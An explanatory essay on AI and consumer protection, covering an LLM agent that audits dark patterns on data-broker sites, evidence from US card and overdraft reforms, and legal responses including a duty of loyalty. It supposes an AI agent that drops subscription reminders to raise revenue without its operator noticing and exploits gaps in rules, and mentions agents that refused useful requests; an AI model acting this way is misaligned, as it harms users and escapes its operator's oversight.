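Checking websites for dark patterns by hand is slow. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do the checking on the sites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law entitles people to see the data these companies hold about them. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, went through each site's process for requesting the data, stopped before submitting anything and reported which of eight dark patterns it had found.

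The researchers had already examined 100 of the sites themselves. On those that the agent got through, it judged correctly whether a pattern was present 86.7% of the time. It found 74.4% of the patterns that people had found, and 88% of its reports were right. Results varied by pattern:

| Dark pattern | Share the agent found | Share of its reports that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting visual elements | 100% | 84% |
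| Unnecessary steps | 91% | 95% |
| Unreasonable barriers, such as demands for identity documents | 86% | 91% |
| Instructions scattered over several pages | 73% | 62% |
| Contradictory information | 71% | 96% |
| Hidden information | 41% | 85% |

The agent did worst at finding hidden information, much as shopping agents did with hidden fees. If a regulator relied on this agent for audits, software that maximized revenue would have an incentive to switch from adding unnecessary steps to hiding information.

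Accuracy also depended on the instructions, and was only 70.8% when the agent had definitions but no worked examples. Telling it to act as an auditor, still without examples, made it report more patterns, but half of its reports were then wrong. The worked examples that raised accuracy came partly from the same 100 sites, so the agent may do worse on other sites.

The agent completed only 81% of the sites. Browser or network errors and security measures that block automated visitors caused just over half of the failures. In most of the others, the agent couldn't find the request process or didn't open every part of the form. If the sites it couldn't complete had as many dark patterns on average as the rest, the agent would find only about 60% of all patterns. Those sites may well have more, because a process that an agent can't find may also be hard for people to find.

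Checking all 456 sites would cost less than $250, at about 52 cents each. Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents to flag suspicious sites for people to review. Human judgment is also uncertain. Their two reviewers agreed only moderately at first, and agreed more after discussing where to draw the line.

### Comparing disclosure, defaults and fee limits

Finding a harmful practice helps only if someone can stop it. A regulator can make sellers disclose a cost, change what happens when the customer does nothing, or limit the charge. American reforms after the 2008 financial crisis tried all three approaches.

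The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 required card statements to show how long it would take to pay off the balance by making only minimum payments, and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. It also restricted penalty fees. Card companies generally couldn't charge more than $25 for a first late payment. They could charge for exceeding the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees in advance, and the fee couldn't be larger than the amount over the limit.

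*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) measured the law's effects using records of 160 million accounts at eight large banks. It compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. Fees and other outcomes for the two kinds of card had moved together before the law, so a later difference was probably due to it.

The disclosure had little effect. The share of account holders paying the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%, and the interest saved was at most about $57 million a year. The fee restrictions saved customers an estimated $11.9 billion a year. Customers with credit scores below 660 saved about $58 per account a year, compared with about $8 for those with higher scores.

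Disclosure can work better when it arrives just before a mistake. Sarin cites British evidence that text alerts about low balances reduced overdrafts by around 25%. Unlike a card statement, which arrives after the spending, an alert may leave time to move money into the account.

American regulators changed the default for overdrafts. Since the summer of 2010, banks have needed a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-time debit card purchases. Without it, they usually decline the transaction at no charge. The rule doesn't cover checks or automatic payments.

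At the large banks in the CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013), 16.1% of accounts had opted in to overdraft coverage by the end of 2011. Overdraft and nonsufficient-funds fees fell by 45% in the second half of 2010 on accounts that hadn't opted in, and rose by 8% on those that had. Among customers with more than ten incidents in the first half of the year, those who didn't opt in saved $347 more over the next six months than those who did. The CFPB cautions that this may overstate the effect of the opt-in rule, because people who expected to overdraw may have been more likely to opt in.

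The heaviest overdrafters were the most likely to give up the protection. About 45% of them opted in, compared with 11% of customers who hadn't overdrawn in the first half of 2010. Some presumably wanted the credit, but the opt-in rate for heavy overdrafters differed by 55 percentage points between the banks with the highest and lowest rates, which suggests that the way banks asked mattered too. The Center for Responsible Lending, a campaign group, argued that the opt-in had not stopped unfair practices and was no substitute for further reform.

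| Rule or measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Payoff information on US card statements | At most $57 million a year in interest saved |
| Text alerts about low balances in the UK | About 25% fewer overdrafts |
| Opt-in for US card overdrafts | Banks lost 15% of their precrisis overdraft revenue |
| CARD Act restrictions on fees | $11.9 billion a year saved |

The last result didn't come from fee limits alone. Over-limit fees accounted for more than half of the savings among customers with low credit scores, and the CARD Act both capped those fees and required customers to opt in. The study is strong evidence against relying on statement disclosures, but it doesn't show that fee limits work better than changed defaults.

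The three kinds of rule also leave an optimizing system different amounts of freedom. Under a disclosure rule, it can search for the wording that people are most likely to ignore, and under an opt-in rule, for the screen that gets the most people to agree. If a rule limits a particular fee, the system gains nothing beyond that limit by confusing people about the fee, though it can look for another source of revenue.

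### Whether sellers recover the money elsewhere

Banks warned that customers would pay for these reforms in other ways. In the hotel model, this would be true on average. Suppose a regulator caps the $20 parking charge at $12. Competing hotels would raise the room price from $90 to $94 to recover the lost revenue. The cap would still help naive guests, who had been overpaying, because their total would fall from $110 to $106, while sophisticated guests would pay $99 instead of $95.

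Card companies don't seem to have recovered the money. Agarwal and colleagues found no offsetting rise in interest charges. Their best estimate of the offset was about zero, and although it was imprecise, they could rule out an offset larger than 61% with 95% confidence. Even at 61%, customers would have kept about $4.6 billion a year. They also found no reduction in credit limits or borrowing, although they couldn't exclude a meaningful change in the number of new accounts.

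The researchers explain that a fee limit can reduce customers' total costs only if competition is imperfect and customers overlook at least part of the fee. Both conditions probably held here. Before the reform, card lending was unusually profitable, and customers with credit scores below 620 paid fees equal to 23.3% of their average balances each year. Issuers could absorb the lost fee income, and raising their advertised interest rates to recover it risked driving customers away.

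Later evidence on the CARD Act is less favorable. Sarin describes work by the economist Scott Nelson suggesting that the law raised interest rates on new accounts and somewhat reduced lending to people with poor credit, though borrowers still gained on average. The recession makes the effect on lending hard to isolate. Sarin finds no evidence that banks recovered the revenue they lost to the overdraft opt-in.

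A cap on debit card processing fees had a different result. Merchants, who pay these fees, were well aware of them. Banks lost $6.5 billion a year and recovered a significant share of it by raising account charges. Evidence from gas stations suggests that merchants kept much of what they saved. Sarin concludes that regulators should target prices that customers overlook. That is promising for rules on forgotten renewals, but a subscription seller with thin profits might have to raise its visible price.

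### Laws that might reach a practice nobody intended

Suppose an AI agent learns to omit reminders because doing so raises revenue, and nobody at the operator has asked for this or noticed it. Whether the law applies to the operator depends on more than the operator's intent.

In the United States, the CFPB adopted a rule in December 2024 that would have required the largest banks to limit overdraft fees to $5 or to their costs, or to treat overdrafts as ordinary loans. The limit would have applied no matter how a bank arrived at its fee. Congress repealed the rule in 2025 before it took effect, and the CFPB can't adopt a substantially similar one without new legislation. The repeal left the 2010 opt-in requirement in place.

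In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. The rule would have required companies to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. In December 2025, the FTC asked for comments on a petition for a new rule. The agency can still enforce the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, as it did against Amazon. That law requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring charges. A company can break it without intending to, although civil penalties depend on what the company knew or should have known. Neither the 2010 law nor the final version of the FTC's rule requires regular reminders, so an agent that stopped sending them could comply with both.

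Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. According to the Act's preamble, the operator need not have intended the harm. An agent that discovered a manipulative technique by itself could therefore fall under the bans, though the word "purposefully" makes this open to dispute.

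The harm must also be significant. A chatbot that encouraged a gambling addiction could meet that threshold, but $100 in forgotten payments per subscriber probably wouldn't. The ban on manipulation also mentions harm to a group, so a regulator might argue for adding up small losses across a million subscribers. The regulator would still have to show that not sending an email is a manipulative or deceptive technique. Forgetfulness alone isn't among the vulnerabilities the Act lists.

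The EU may soon have a broader law. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to tackle unfair commercial practices online (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). The proposal would ban online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This test depends on a design's likely effect, so it should cover designs that software chose. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface and would not require significant harm. The Commission could add to a list of banned designs without a new law, and could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

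The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act might still not cover a company that stops sending reminder emails, because the company can do this without changing its interface. Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers* reports that the proposal would also make digital contracts easier to cancel. That wouldn't help people who have forgotten they have one.

Some parts of the proposal depend on what the trader knows. A ban on harmful personalized prices would apply only if the trader knew with reasonable certainty that the customer was a minor or vulnerable. An AI agent might infer this from a conversation without any employee learning of it, and courts would have to decide whether the trader knew. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people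 adequately when AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and member states still have to approve the proposal and may change it.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires subscription sellers to send a reminder before a trial ends and generally at least every six months after that, and to make canceling easy. Ministers decide when these requirements take effect, and have postponed them from the original target of spring 2026. Because the Act requires a particular action, a seller whose software omitted a reminder would break the rule even if no one intended the omission.

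However, if each reminder works as well as before, sending one every six months in the $10 subscription reduces the average number of unwanted payments from 19 to only about 16, compared with 9 for monthly reminders. An agent that sent only the legally required reminders would keep about $70 of the $100 it gained by dropping monthly reminders.

### A duty of loyalty

Laws that list prohibited practices will always miss some that an optimizing system can find. One response is to impose a duty of loyalty, a legal obligation to put the interests of the people you serve ahead of your own. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty to their clients and beneficiaries. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar obligations for companies that collect people's data, and he calls these companies "information fiduciaries."

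If the operator of an AI assistant owed this duty, a court would ask whether the assistant had sacrificed the user's interests for the operator's gain. The court wouldn't need to find that an employee had planned this or that a rule named the practice. The duty could also apply to the assistant's objective. Scoring a shopping assistant on revenue from its user creates a conflict of interest, much as paying a doctor for each prescription would. The operator would then have a reason to change how the assistant is scored before anyone was harmed.

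The main objection is that many systems serve two parties. Lina Khan and David Pozen have argued, against Balkin's proposal, that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. An airline's refund chatbot likewise can't be wholly loyal to both the airline and the passenger.

A narrower duty could depend on the system's role. An assistant that offers to find the best product for someone would have to put that person's interests first. A seller's chatbot could openly represent the seller, but couldn't profit from a customer's mistake if it had caused the mistake or could plainly see it. The airline's chatbot could refuse a refund the airline didn't owe, but couldn't let a passenger give up a refund the airline did owe. Companies might respond by labeling every assistant a sales agent, so courts would have to consider how the assistant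 behaved as well as its label.

Another objection is that restoring the monthly reminder would cost the operator $100 per subscriber, which might lead it to raise its price. That is a weak argument for taking money from people who don't want the service. Legal uncertainty is a stronger objection, because large companies can pay for lawyers and outside audits more easily than small ones, and a cautious operator might make its assistant refuse useful requests, as some of the agents that Li and Shi tested did.

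Critics can also fairly call the duty vague. A court would struggle with the case of a user who came to enjoy spending three hours a day on an app. Courts could begin with forgotten subscriptions and unpaid refunds, which are much easier cases. Regulators could also specify some safe practices, such as a reminder before each charge.

An optimizing system can go right up to a precise legal limit, just as it can with an operator's own limits. A general duty has the advantage of giving it no exact line to approach. But an operator can't train a system directly on a judgment that a court may make years later, so it would have to translate the duty into measurements and instructions, and the system could exploit gaps in those too. The operator would still be responsible for the result, which gives it a reason to look for those gaps.
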